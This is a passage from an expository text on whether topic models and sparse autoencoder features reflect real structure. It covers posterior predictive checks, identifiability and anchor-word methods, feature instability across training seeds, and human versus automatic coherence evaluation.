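Blei and Lafferty used their dynamic topic model of *Science* to find the articles closest to one from 1994 about summarising machine-readable texts. The ten closest included a 1962 article on coding punched cards and one from 1899 called "The Storing of Pamphlets". All three are about keeping track of documents, in the language of different periods. A historian of libraries could use that result without believing that topics exist.

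Blei and Lafferty ended their chapter by warning that the topics are not "definitive". Fitting a model produces patterns whether or not they are "naturally" there, and a different starting point produces different patterns. This warning is hard to reconcile with their opening description of topic models as a means of "uncovering the underlying semantic structure" of a collection.

Xing and colleagues took a similar position on their news-video harmonium, which was not mainly meant to capture exact meanings. They knew that different weights can give the same probabilities, but addressed this only by choosing sensible starting weights. They suggested that anyone who wanted more accurate themes could run a clustering program on the hidden values afterwards.

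### Box's loop and posterior predictive checks

If a topic need not be real, users need some other way to tell a good one from a bad one. Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, described a procedure he called Box's loop, after the statistician George Box. A researcher builds a simple model of the structure the data might have, computes the posterior, compares the model with the data, revises it and starts again. The comparison is necessary because the computation returns an answer whatever the data are like. For example, a program set to find four clusters will report four even if the data contain none.

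One way to criticise a model is to test its predictions on unseen data, as Blei and colleagues did with perplexity. Another is the posterior predictive check, which tests whether the model is good enough in the respects that matter to its user:

1. Choose a quantity T that measures something the model ought to get right.
2. Draw the hidden variables from the posterior and use them to generate an artificial data set, called a replica.
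3. Compute T for the replica and for the real data.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often the replica has the larger value.

The result estimates the probability

PPC = P(T(x_rep) > T(x) | x)

where x is the real data set and x_rep a replica. A value near 0 or 1 means that the real data look unlike anything the model would normally produce. Blei's examples include a study of reaction times in people with and without schizophrenia. The statisticians who ran it checked three quantities, including the largest and smallest variances among the people with schizophrenia, and went through four increasingly complex models before settling on one.

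A model can be useful without being true. In his lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, Blei (2011) repeats Box's point that every model is an approximation and adds that some are not even approximations. He describes many as "convenient formalisms" for specifying a hidden structure that may suggest hypotheses or predictions.

### Checking the topics of the House of Commons

In *Measuring Confidence in Temporal Topic Models with Posterior Predictive Checks*, Mimno and Blei fitted LDA to 543,112 speeches, about 55 million words, given in the British House of Commons between 1830 and 1891. A historian might want to chart how much attention Parliament gave to each topic over time. The historian would have to assume that a topic's words do not depend on the date. If that is true, replacing the words with topics loses nothing that matters to the chart.

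To test the assumption, Mimno and Blei divided the speeches into 305 volumes of about three weeks each and counted how often each word of a topic occurred in each volume. They then computed the mutual information between words and volumes:

MI = Σ p(w, t) log [ p(w, t) / (p(w) p(t)) ], summed over the words w and volumes t.

All the probabilities refer to words within a single topic. Mutual information is zero when word and date are independent, but chance usually makes the measured value slightly higher. So for each topic they generated 100 replicas, each with the same number of words per volume as the real topic but with the words drawn from the topic's overall frequencies. The replicas show how much mutual information to expect if the topic's vocabulary doesn't change over time.

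For example, a topic might have 20 words, ten in each of two years. In the first year eight are "goal" and two are "match", and in the second year the numbers are reversed. The mutual information between word and year is 0.19 (using natural logarithms). In the replicas, every word is equally likely to be "goal" or "match", and only about one replica in a hundred has a value that high, so the topic's vocabulary has probably changed.

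In the Commons speeches, mutual information was consistently higher in the real data than in the replicas. With 300 topics, the replicas had on average 81% of the real mutual information, a gap of about 80 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance. The mismatch varied a lot from topic to topic. In one topic, whose word list began with "ships", "vessels", "admiralty" and "iron", the words that contributed most to the mismatch were "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden", because the navy replaced wooden ships with ironclads in those years. A chart of this topic would show how much Parliament talked about ships but not that the ships had changed.

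The topics were still useful. They followed the date more closely than single words did, although the model had no dates to learn from. Mimno and Blei thought this might be because topics group rare words and separate the senses of common ones. They recommended reporting measures of topic quality alongside any trends in topics.

*Bayesian Checking for Topic Models* (2011) extended the idea from dates to document labels. Blei later explained that nobody realistically expects a large exploratory model to pass such a check as a whole. The check is meant to find the topics that fit badly, so that users can concentrate on the rest.

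### Validation in a study of arts funding

A posterior predictive check tests a topic's words but not its label. The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart argue more broadly that researchers must validate a method of automated text analysis anew for every use.

In *Exploiting affinities between topic modeling and the sociological perspective on culture*, DiMaggio, Nag and Blei (2013) studied how American newspapers wrote about public money for the arts. The National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency, became the target of conservative campaigns in 1989 because it had supported art that critics called obscene or sacrilegious. DiMaggio and colleagues wanted to know whether press coverage had changed before or during these campaigns.

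They searched five newspapers for articles from 1986 to 1997 that mentioned government support for the arts, however briefly. They screened the results by hand, partly to remove articles about the National Education Association, which has the same initials as the National Endowment for the Arts. This left 7,958 articles, to which they fitted 12 topics, a number chosen for interpretability and usefulness. They printed the 100 most probable words of every topic, where most studies print about ten, and used these to sort the topics into groups. Three topics were about conflict. One contained "mapplethorpe", "obscenity" and "censorship", another covered budget votes in Congress, and the third covered election campaigns and the religious right.

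They also compared their topics with those from a pilot study, which used a partly different set of newspapers and identified some of the articles in a cruder way. The topics were very similar. This is good evidence that the topics did not depend on the exact choice of articles, but it can't show that the labels are right, since a misleading topic may appear in both studies. To test a label, someone has to read documents, as Carter and colleagues did for their Antarctic topics.

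### When a topic gets a name

The most common complaint about the summary view is that people abandon it as soon as a topic has a name. The 2003 paper already contains names such as "Education", given to a word list that included two Haitian leaders. DiMaggio and colleagues cited the page with the footnote when they argued that the method doesn't require topics to be interpretable. A program that finds documents that need redaction, for example, doesn't need readable topics. But they called interpretability "crucial" in the study of culture and wrote that many topics may be viewed as frames, meaning contexts that prompt particular associations in a reader.

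That is a claim about readers' minds, and word counts from newspapers can't establish it. It also fits some of the 12 topics much better than others. The words about obscenity and censorship could well prompt associations. But another topic consists largely of weekdays, dates and times, with terms such as "saturday", "tickets" and "730" that evidently come from event listings, and it is hard to see that topic as a frame for anything.

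The historian Benjamin Schmidt argued in *Words Alone* (2013) that this problem is widespread. He wrote that humanities scholars who use topics assume that a topic is coherent, so that its words have something in common, and stable, so that it means the same thing in different kinds of documents. They usually check neither assumption beyond looking at the top words.

Schmidt used data that can be plotted on a map to show how top words can mislead. He took several thousand American ships' logs from the nineteenth century and treated each voyage as a document and each day's position as a word. One topic in a nine-topic model combined the shipping route between the eastern United States and England with the whaling grounds of the Pacific. Seven of its ten most frequent positions were on the Atlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds, so he might have labelled it "transatlantic shipping".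 The mistake is obvious on a map, but topics made of words can't be mapped this way, and Schmidt thought a scholar who noticed such a combination in a text might invent a story to explain it.

Schmidt then tested the stability of topics on about 3,500 articles from PMLA, a journal of literary scholarship. Goldstone and Underwood had used topic models to study the journal's history in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, and Schmidt reproduced their general approach with default settings. One of his 125 topics began "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers", which might suggest education in the late nineteenth century. He split the topic's words at their median year, 1959. The earlier half seemed to be about universities founded on land grants, and the later half about Mark Twain. The degrees "BS" and "BA" were the third and fourth most common words in the earlier half, but only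 115th and 570th in the later one. The software ignored capitalization, so "grant" may have joined the land grants to Ulysses Grant, whose autobiography Twain helped to publish.

Schmidt acknowledged that he had picked one of the worst topics and hadn't tuned the model. A random sample of 12 topics was better, though some still changed over time.

Whether such errors matter depends on how the topics are used. A reader browsing an archive by topic can skip a misfiled article, but in a chart of a topic over several decades, the misfiled words become part of the finding. Researchers have also used topics to measure the speed of cultural change. Underwood's *Do topic models warp time?* describes work that compares the topic proportions of texts or songs from different dates and infers rapid change where they differ greatly. One such study, from 2015, concluded that changes linked to hip-hop had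 altered popular music more than the British invasion of the 1960s. Such a measure would miss the change from wooden ships to ironclads, because that change happened within a single topic.

### The defenders' reply

Blei answered the general worry in *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, an essay for humanities scholars, where he wrote that interpreting texts remains the scholar's job. A model built with a theory in mind "cannot provide evidence for the theory", since the theory is already among its assumptions, although he allowed in a footnote that some methods get around this. The model's purpose is to direct the scholar to evidence in the texts. On this account, someone who treats the "transatlantic shipping" topic as a discovery has made a mistake that using the model does not require.

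The defenders can also point out that their own methods would catch many of these errors. Schmidt's split at 1959 is a simple version of the test that Mimno and Blei had applied to the Commons speeches. Schmidt wanted the standard software to include checks for instability, and he noted that specialists already knew about topics that join unrelated subjects and had ways of finding them.

This reply is convincing about individual errors. But if topics only direct scholars to evidence, a chart of topic shares is not evidence by itself, and many published charts would need support from the underlying texts.

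The summary view also does not answer one of Schmidt's objections, which concerns who can take part in the argument. Suppose someone plots how often "Istanbul" appears in a large collection of books, sees it rise around 1930, and concludes that Atatürk's policies had rescued a little city from obscurity. Anyone who knows Turkey can correct this, because English speakers had mostly called the city Constantinople until then. If the same person presents a topic model, only people who understand topic models can say what went wrong.

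## Do the data determine the hidden units?

Many different sets of topics can fit a collection equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its hidden structure fits the data, apart from the order in which the hidden units are listed. If a model is not identifiable, the name on a hidden unit may describe the solution that the program happened to reach, and more documents will not correct this.

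This is a serious problem for the generative view, because two different sets of topics cannot both be the source of the same words. It matters little for the summary view, since two different summaries can both be useful.

### Rotating a harmonium

Rotating the weights in the harmonium of Welling and colleagues leaves every document's probability unchanged, because the normal hidden units affect it only through the sum of squares Σ sⱼ², where sⱼ is the weighted sum of the document's words for unit j. If there are two units, s₁ and s₂ are like the coordinates of a point on a map, and the sum of squares is the point's squared distance from the centre. Turning the map changes the coordinates but not the distance. The general rule replaces the weights W of each unit by

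Wⱼ → Σ Uⱼₖ Wₖ, summed over the units k, with UᵀU = I,

where U is any matrix that rotates or mirrors the hidden space.

In the toy vocabulary, one unit could contrast sport with politics and the other could pick out things people count. Turning them by 45° gives two new units:

| | goal | match | vote | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport unit | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Counting unit | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
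| First unit after the turn | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Second unit after the turn | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

For "goal match vote", the original units have sums of 1 and 1, and the new ones have sums of 1.41 and 0. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, and the two totals are equal for every possible document. But the new units contrast "goal" with "tax" and "vote" with "match", so the label "sport" fits neither of them.

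Welling and colleagues therefore fixed the axes by convention. They shifted the hidden values to have an average of zero, then aligned the axes with the directions in which the documents varied most, which makes the hidden values roughly uncorrelated. This makes the axes reproducible, but it doesn't turn them into themes. Adding new documents can change the direction of greatest variation, which rotates the axes even though the old documents haven't changed.

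The news-video model of Xing and colleagues contains the same sum of squares, taken over words and colours together. Its "latent topic aspects" included units for weather, basketball and aeroplanes, but rotated units that blended the three would have fitted the data exactly as well.

The freedom to rotate comes from the normal distribution of the hidden units. Binary units can't rotate, because a blend of two on/off units is no longer on or off, but they can flip. A unit that is on for sport is equivalent to one that is on for everything except sport, provided the word biases change to compensate. Topics in LDA can't rotate freely either, because a word's probability can't be negative, but different sets of topics can still fit the data equally well.

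### Two words and many pairs of topics

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "goal" and "vote", so the probability of "goal" is enough to describe a topic. In one archive, the probability of "goal" is spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 across documents, and the documents are so long that we can measure it exactly in each one. The table shows how each of three pairs of topics would account for four of the documents.

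| Document's probability of "goal" | Share of the "goal" topic if the topics are 0 and 1 | If they are 0.1 and 0.8 | If they are 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 43% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 86% | 100% |

All three pairs reproduce every document exactly, as does any pair with one topic at 0.3 or below and the other at 0.7 or above. The pairs differ in whether the last document is entirely about one topic or a mixture. We can't tell which is right from the archive, however many documents it holds, unless we know something about how the shares are distributed.

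In *Learning Topic Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) described the general case geometrically. Each document is a point, and the topics are the corners of a shape that encloses all the points. With three topics the shape is a triangle, and usually many different triangles can enclose the same points. They concluded that without further constraints a topic model is almost never identifiable.

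One response is to report the full range of values that the data allow. Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit built algorithms that search the equivalent sets of topics for the smallest and largest value of any quantity a researcher cares about, and used them to re-examine a study of how greater transparency changed monetary policy discussions in the United States. In the two-word archive, the "goal" share of the document at 0.4 could be anything from 14% to 57%. However, a document with a higher probability of "goal" has a larger share under every pair of topics, so the data determine the ranking of the documents even though they don't determine the shares.

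### Two assumptions with opposite answers

The other response is to add an assumption that leaves only one set of topics. *Learning Topic Models* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2012) assumes that every topic has an anchor word, which has a reasonable probability in that topic and practically none in any other. The paper's example is "soccer" for a topic about sport. Anchor words may be rare, and most documents may contain none, but an anchor word in a document shows that its topic is present.

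In the two-word archive, "goal" is an anchor word only if the other topic never produces it, and the same is true of "vote". If both are anchor words, the only possible topics are those at 0 and 1, each of which produces a single word.

Chen and colleagues instead chose the smallest shape that encloses the documents, which gives topics at 0.3 and 0.7. LDA tends towards the same choice when every mixture is equally likely in advance. Topics at 0 and 1 then spread their probability over an interval of length 1, while topics at 0.3 and 0.7 spread it over an interval of length 0.4 and so make each document 2.5 times as probable. After ten documents the ratio is about 9,500 to 1. Even if the documents were really moderate mixtures of topics at 0 and 1, LDA would still return 0.3 and 0.7 on every run.

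Each assumption gives a single set of topics, but the two sets differ. To show that the topics produced the words, one therefore needs a reason to believe the assumption, in addition to getting the same topics every time.

With three or more topics, even the smallest shape around the documents may not be unique. If the documents fill a disc, for example, the smallest triangle around it can point in any direction. Chen and colleagues excluded such cases with a condition called "sufficiently scattered". For three topics, it roughly requires the documents to spread beyond the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. This is weaker than requiring anchor words or single-topic documents.

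### Recovering topics from anchor words

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues works from a table of how often two words occur in the same document. The next example has two topics. Sport gives "goal" 0.8 and "vote" 0.2, and politics gives "vote" 0.4 and "tax" 0.6, so "goal" and "tax" are anchor words. If every mixture of the topics is equally likely, two words taken from the same document have these probabilities:

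| First word | Second word: goal | vote | tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.213 | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.4 |
| vote | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.3 |
| tax | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.3 |

An algorithm that sees only this table can recover the topics in three steps:

1. Divide each row by its total, which gives the typical company of each word. The row for "vote" is then one third of the row for "goal" plus two thirds of the row for "tax". Every ordinary word is an average of the anchor words in this way, so the anchor words are the rows at the corners.
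2. Find the probability of each anchor word in its own topic. If z₁ and z₂ are the reciprocals of these probabilities, then 0.213 z₁ + 0.080 z₂ = 0.4 and 0.080 z₁ + 0.120 z₂ = 0.3. The solution is z₁ = 1.25 and z₂ = 1.67, which gives "goal" a probability of 0.8 in its topic and "tax" 0.6.
3. Fill in the other words with similar equations. Here only "vote" is left, so it must have the remaining 0.2 in sport and 0.4 in politics.

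With real documents, the table contains noise. Arora and colleagues split each document in half and compared words across the halves, so that the errors in one half are independent of those in the other. They proved that words that are nearly anchors are good enough, and that the estimated topics approach the true ones as documents accumulate, even if the documents are short and the topics are correlated. But the number of documents their guarantee requires grows with 1/p⁶, where p is the lowest probability of an anchor word in its topic, so halving p multiplies that number by 64. The method also can't recover the exact topic shares of a short document, which has too few words to estimate them.

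Arora and colleagues considered anchor words a mild assumption. A vocabulary has thousands of words and a model usually has 50 to 100 topics, so each topic seems likely to have at least one word to itself. They also cited earlier work that found anchor words in topics fitted to real data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because those fitted topics are only one of many possible sets. Chen and colleagues thought the assumption often fails, because topics are correlated and share keywords.

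*On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models* (Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether anchor words exist. The paper applies the test to two datasets of monetary policy discussions at the US Federal Reserve and rejects the assumption in one. The test can show that no set of topics with anchor words fits the data, but when one such set does fit, as in the two-word archive, others may fit too.

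### Pairs and triples of words

*A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues, 2012) replaces the anchor-word assumption with an assumption about the mixtures. The paper explains that some assumption is necessary because, if nothing is known about how the mixtures are distributed, word statistics reveal at most the space that the topics span, not the topics themselves. With normally distributed mixtures, for example, any change of axes in the topics can be cancelled by the opposite change in the mixtures, which is the same obstacle as in the harmonium.

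For LDA, their method requires that no topic be a combination of the others and that the user know α₀, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Count how often single words, pairs of words and triples of words occur in the same document.
2. Correct the pairs for the words' overall frequencies. The corrected table is E[x₁x₂ᵀ] − (α₀ / (α₀ + 1)) μμᵀ, where the first term holds the pair frequencies and μ the frequencies of single words. The triples need a similar correction.
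3. Use the pairs to rescale the space so that the topics, suitably scaled, become perpendicular directions of equal length. The only thing still unknown is a rotation.
4. Use the triples to find the rotation. With normally distributed mixtures this step would fail, because their triples add nothing to what the pairs already contain.
5. Undo the rescaling and make each topic add up to 1.

Documents of three words are enough to determine the topics, and the program needs no starting guess that could lead it astray. But the topics it finds depend on the assumed α₀. In the two-word archive, assuming α₀ = 2 gives topics in which "goal" has probability 0.3 and 0.7, while assuming α₀ = 17.75 gives topics in which it has probability 0 and 1. Both models give "goal" a probability of 0.5, "goal goal" 0.263 and "goal goal goal" 0.145. They first differ on documents of four words, where the probability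 of four goals is 8.28% under the first and 8.30% under the second. Only a very large collection would reveal the difference, and only if the mixtures really followed a Dirichlet distribution.

That condition is doubtful for text, where topics are often correlated. Having to supply α₀ is less of a burden, since people who fit LDA usually choose all of its Dirichlet parameters by hand.

### Programs that stop too early

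Even if only one set of topics is best, a program may not find it. Arora and colleagues proved that finding the topics with the highest likelihood is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The usual methods improve a starting guess step by step and can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. LDA's topics therefore depend on the starting point.

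Carbonetto, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization Algorithms Generally Improve Topic Model Fits*, treated fitting a topic model as the problem of approximating the table of word counts by multiplying two smaller tables with no negative numbers. Recent algorithms for that problem often fitted the documents much better than the standard topic-model algorithms, and in less time. Some published topics may therefore reflect where a slow algorithm stopped rather than the topics that best explain the documents.

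### Sparse autoencoders with different random seeds

A direct test of stability is to train the same model twice from different random starting weights and compare the results. Researchers have done this on a large scale with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a language model's activations from a few active features at a time.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and only the random seed differed. Each feature has one list of weights that detects it in the activations and another that writes it back. For each kind of weight, Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize their total similarity.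 They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities, which equal 1 for identical directions, were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared between the two autoencoders. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features occurred in only one. Many of these features were still easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Its nearest partner in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation marks. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. This is close to the summary view of topics.

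Two autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction, but for one common type of autoencoder only 2% of the features matched those of the large run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In one poorly matched pair, the small run's feature responded to medical topics such as cancer, and the large run's responded to mathematical expressions and code.

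Some features are much more stable than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, again changing only the seed. It counted how often a similar feature reappeared in the other 95 runs, using the same 0.7 threshold for the weights that write a feature back. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

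Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. This looks like the rotation problem in the harmonium, where the space is fixed but the axes are not. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce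 instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training on reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. An autoencoder trained only on examples where "goal" and "match" appear together could represent them as one feature or two.

Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. Most of these experiments used designs that fix the number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried an older design that penalises activity instead. Only 0.3% of its features were unstable and 81% were stable, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. As with the two-word archive, part of the stability comes from the training objective, not the data.

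Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of active features makes a large difference. They trained three autoencoders with 8,192 features at each of three settings, on an even smaller Pythia model, and called a feature stable if it reappeared in both of the other runs:

| Active features at a time | Features in use | Stable features |
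|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Lim and colleagues then tried to predict stability from a single run, which would avoid the need to train several. With 64 active features, they used six simple statistics to rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single statistic was how closely a feature's direction was surrounded by those of other features in the same autoencoder. They had expected isolated features to be the stable ones, but crowded features reappeared more often.

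These percentages probably overstate how reproducible features are, because the runs with different seeds were trained on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues noted that this makes features easier to match. The language models were also all small by current standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds whenever they evaluate a sparse autoencoder.

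Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Very few of the features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of them could score highly. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature would appear in another run.

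## Do people agree on what a topic means?

A topic's label can be wrong even if the program finds the same topic on every run. Labeling a topic "sport" implies that its top words belong together, that other people would also call it "sport", and that documents with a large share of the topic are about sport. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. The words "goal", "match" and "league" clearly belong together, but one reader may call them "football" and another "hockey", and the model may also give the topic a large share of a speech about the government's goals. Researchers have tested the three claims with different experiments, and a model that does well on one often does badly on another.

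### Finding the intruder

For years, researchers judged topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model gives to documents it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another form. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tasks that instead use people's judgments to test the meaning of topics.

The word intrusion task tests whether a topic's words belong together. People see six words in random order. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess. The score, called model precision, is the fraction of people who find the intruder. Random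 guessing would score about 17%.

The topic intrusion task tests whether topics fit documents. People read the title and first few sentences of a document and see four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three of them have the largest shares in the document according to the model. The fourth is the intruder, which the experimenters drew at random from the topics with low shares. The score for a document is

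topic log odds = average of log(θ_intruder / θ_chosen), taken over the people,

where θ_intruder is the model's share for the real intruder and θ_chosen is its share for the topic that a person picked. If everyone finds the intruder, the score is 0. Suppose that the intruder has a share of 0.1%, and that six of eight people find it while two pick a topic with a share of 10%. Each mistake contributes log(0.001 / 0.1), or −4.6, so the average is −1.15. A mistake costs more when the model gave the chosen topic a larger share.

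Chang and colleagues fitted three models (Hofmann's aspect model, LDA and the correlated topic model) to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge. Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, did each task.

The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen articles best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its likelihood corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,615, compared with 1,680 for LDA and 1,695 for the aspect model. But it generally did worst on both human tasks. Across the fitted models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower precision, and fitting more topics produced finer ones that people found harder to recognise.

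Chang and colleagues suggested that the word task may have been unfair to the correlated topic model, since the intruder words could come from a closely related topic. The models also differed little in prediction, by about 5% in perplexity in the example above. The experiment therefore shows that a model that predicts slightly better doesn't necessarily have more meaningful topics, but it can't show how a large improvement in prediction would affect them. Lauly and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in their neural networks.

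For some LDA topics, people easily found the intruder, as when it was mixed with "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another topic had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's five most probable words. "Taxis" resembles "Namphy" in LDA's "Education" topic. People and the model agreed closely about the topics of the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly about those of the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

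### Coherence as a formula

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a formula that could replace them. The usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

NPMI(v, w) = log[ p(v, w) / (p(v) p(w)) ] / (−log p(v, w))

Here p(w) is the fraction of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain the word w, and p(v, w) is the fraction that contain both words. The counts come from a reference collection, which may be much larger than the collection being studied. NPMI is 1 if the two words only occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together. A topic's coherence is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words, or 45 pairs for ten words.

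Suppose a reference collection has 1,000 passages, and "goal", "match" and "vote" each occur in 100 of them. By chance, we would expect any two of these words to appear together in ten passages.

| Pair | Stretches with both words | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| goal, match | 50 | 0.54 |
| goal, vote | 10 | 0 |
| match, vote | 5 | −0.13 |

The list "goal, match, vote" has an average of 0.14. If "league" replaced "vote" and appeared with each of the other words in 50 stretches of text, the average would rise to 0.54.

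NPMI uses no dictionary and no human judgement, so people have to check that it measures what they mean by coherence. Jey Han Lau, David Newman and Timothy Baldwin found in 2014 that it correlated with human ratings and intrusion scores, especially when the scores were averaged over all of a model's topics. Their evidence came from older models such as LDA.

### Where the formula and the readers disagree

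Neural topic models, which learn topics by training a neural network, later reached much higher NPMI scores than those in the 2014 study. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed better coherence, but none tested this systematically with people. Only ten explicitly stated which reference collection they used, although the score depends on it.

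Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models, the Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model. They fitted each model with 50 topics to Wikipedia and to the *New York Times*, and at least 15 people judged each topic. One group did word intrusion, and another rated how related each topic's top ten words were on a scale from 1 to 3.

The Dirichlet-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. The differences were much smaller in human judgments, where the Dirichlet-VAE did better on the intrusion task and LDA did better on the rating task. For single topics, the rank correlation between the automatic and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, where 1 means both put the topics in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. This range includes the results for C_v, another common coherence score that is also built on NPMI but uses longer stretches of text.

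These correlations are real but weak, and researchers need stronger ones to use the scores to decide which model is better. To estimate how often such decisions go wrong, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from their pool and treated them as the output of two models. When the best automatic scores found a significant difference between the sets, human judgements showed no meaningful difference about one time in five. For some versions of NPMI, this happened nearly half the time.

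Some of the topics on which people and NPMI disagreed most are instructive:

| Some of the top words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, board_of_directors, heartfelt | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
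| city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI gives high scores to specialised words that rarely occur apart, such as the abbreviations in company earnings reports. It gives low scores to words such as "city" and "governor", perhaps because related words often appear in the same article but more than ten words apart. People said they knew the words in more than 90% of cases for LDA and the Embedded Topic Model, but only about 70% for the Dirichlet-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues removed the answers of people who didn't know the words, the Dirichlet-VAE's human scores rose considerably, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

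The topics about bedrooms and condolences are also a problem for the human tasks. They come from property listings and death notices in the *New York Times*, and an editor at the paper could label both immediately. Most people who saw only the words failed to find the intruder, and their results were not far above guessing. A topic's label can therefore fit its documents well even when its words do not seem to belong together.

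### Philosophy students and philosophy journals

One would expect readers who know the field to do better, and a more recent experiment used such readers. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from eight philosophy of science journals. They recruited ten philosophy undergraduates, five for each of two tasks, and collected nearly 4,000 answers.

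In the word intrusion task, students saw the four top words of a topic and one intruder. They agreed well with each other, but not with C_v:

| Model | C_v coherence, depending on the number of topics | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 69% |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 90% |

Top2Vec groups documents by numerical representations of their text and describes each group by the words closest to its centre. It had the highest coherence of the six models but the worst result with the students, while BERTopic had the best result with the students and the second-lowest coherence. This mismatch also casts doubt on the automatic scores on which LDA did better than BERTopic for papers about bias in AI.

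Prouteau and colleagues found that students had more trouble spotting intruders that were closer in meaning to the topic's words. Correcting for this flaw in the task did not change the ranking of the models, but the confidence intervals were wide, so small differences between the models mean little.

Their other task, topic word mixing, tests whether a model's topics are distinct. This matters for labels, since a reader may have to give two overlapping topics the same name. Students saw eight words and had to decide whether they came from one topic or two. The mixed sets combined the top words of two very similar topics, four from each, with one topic's words in bold so that students did not have to sort them. Top2Vec scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, and the other models scored slightly lower.

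Top2Vec's topics were thus easy to tell apart but often contained a word that seemed not to belong. The students agreed much less about mixing than about intrusion. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.27 for mixing and 0.69 for intrusion.

### Writing a label and using it

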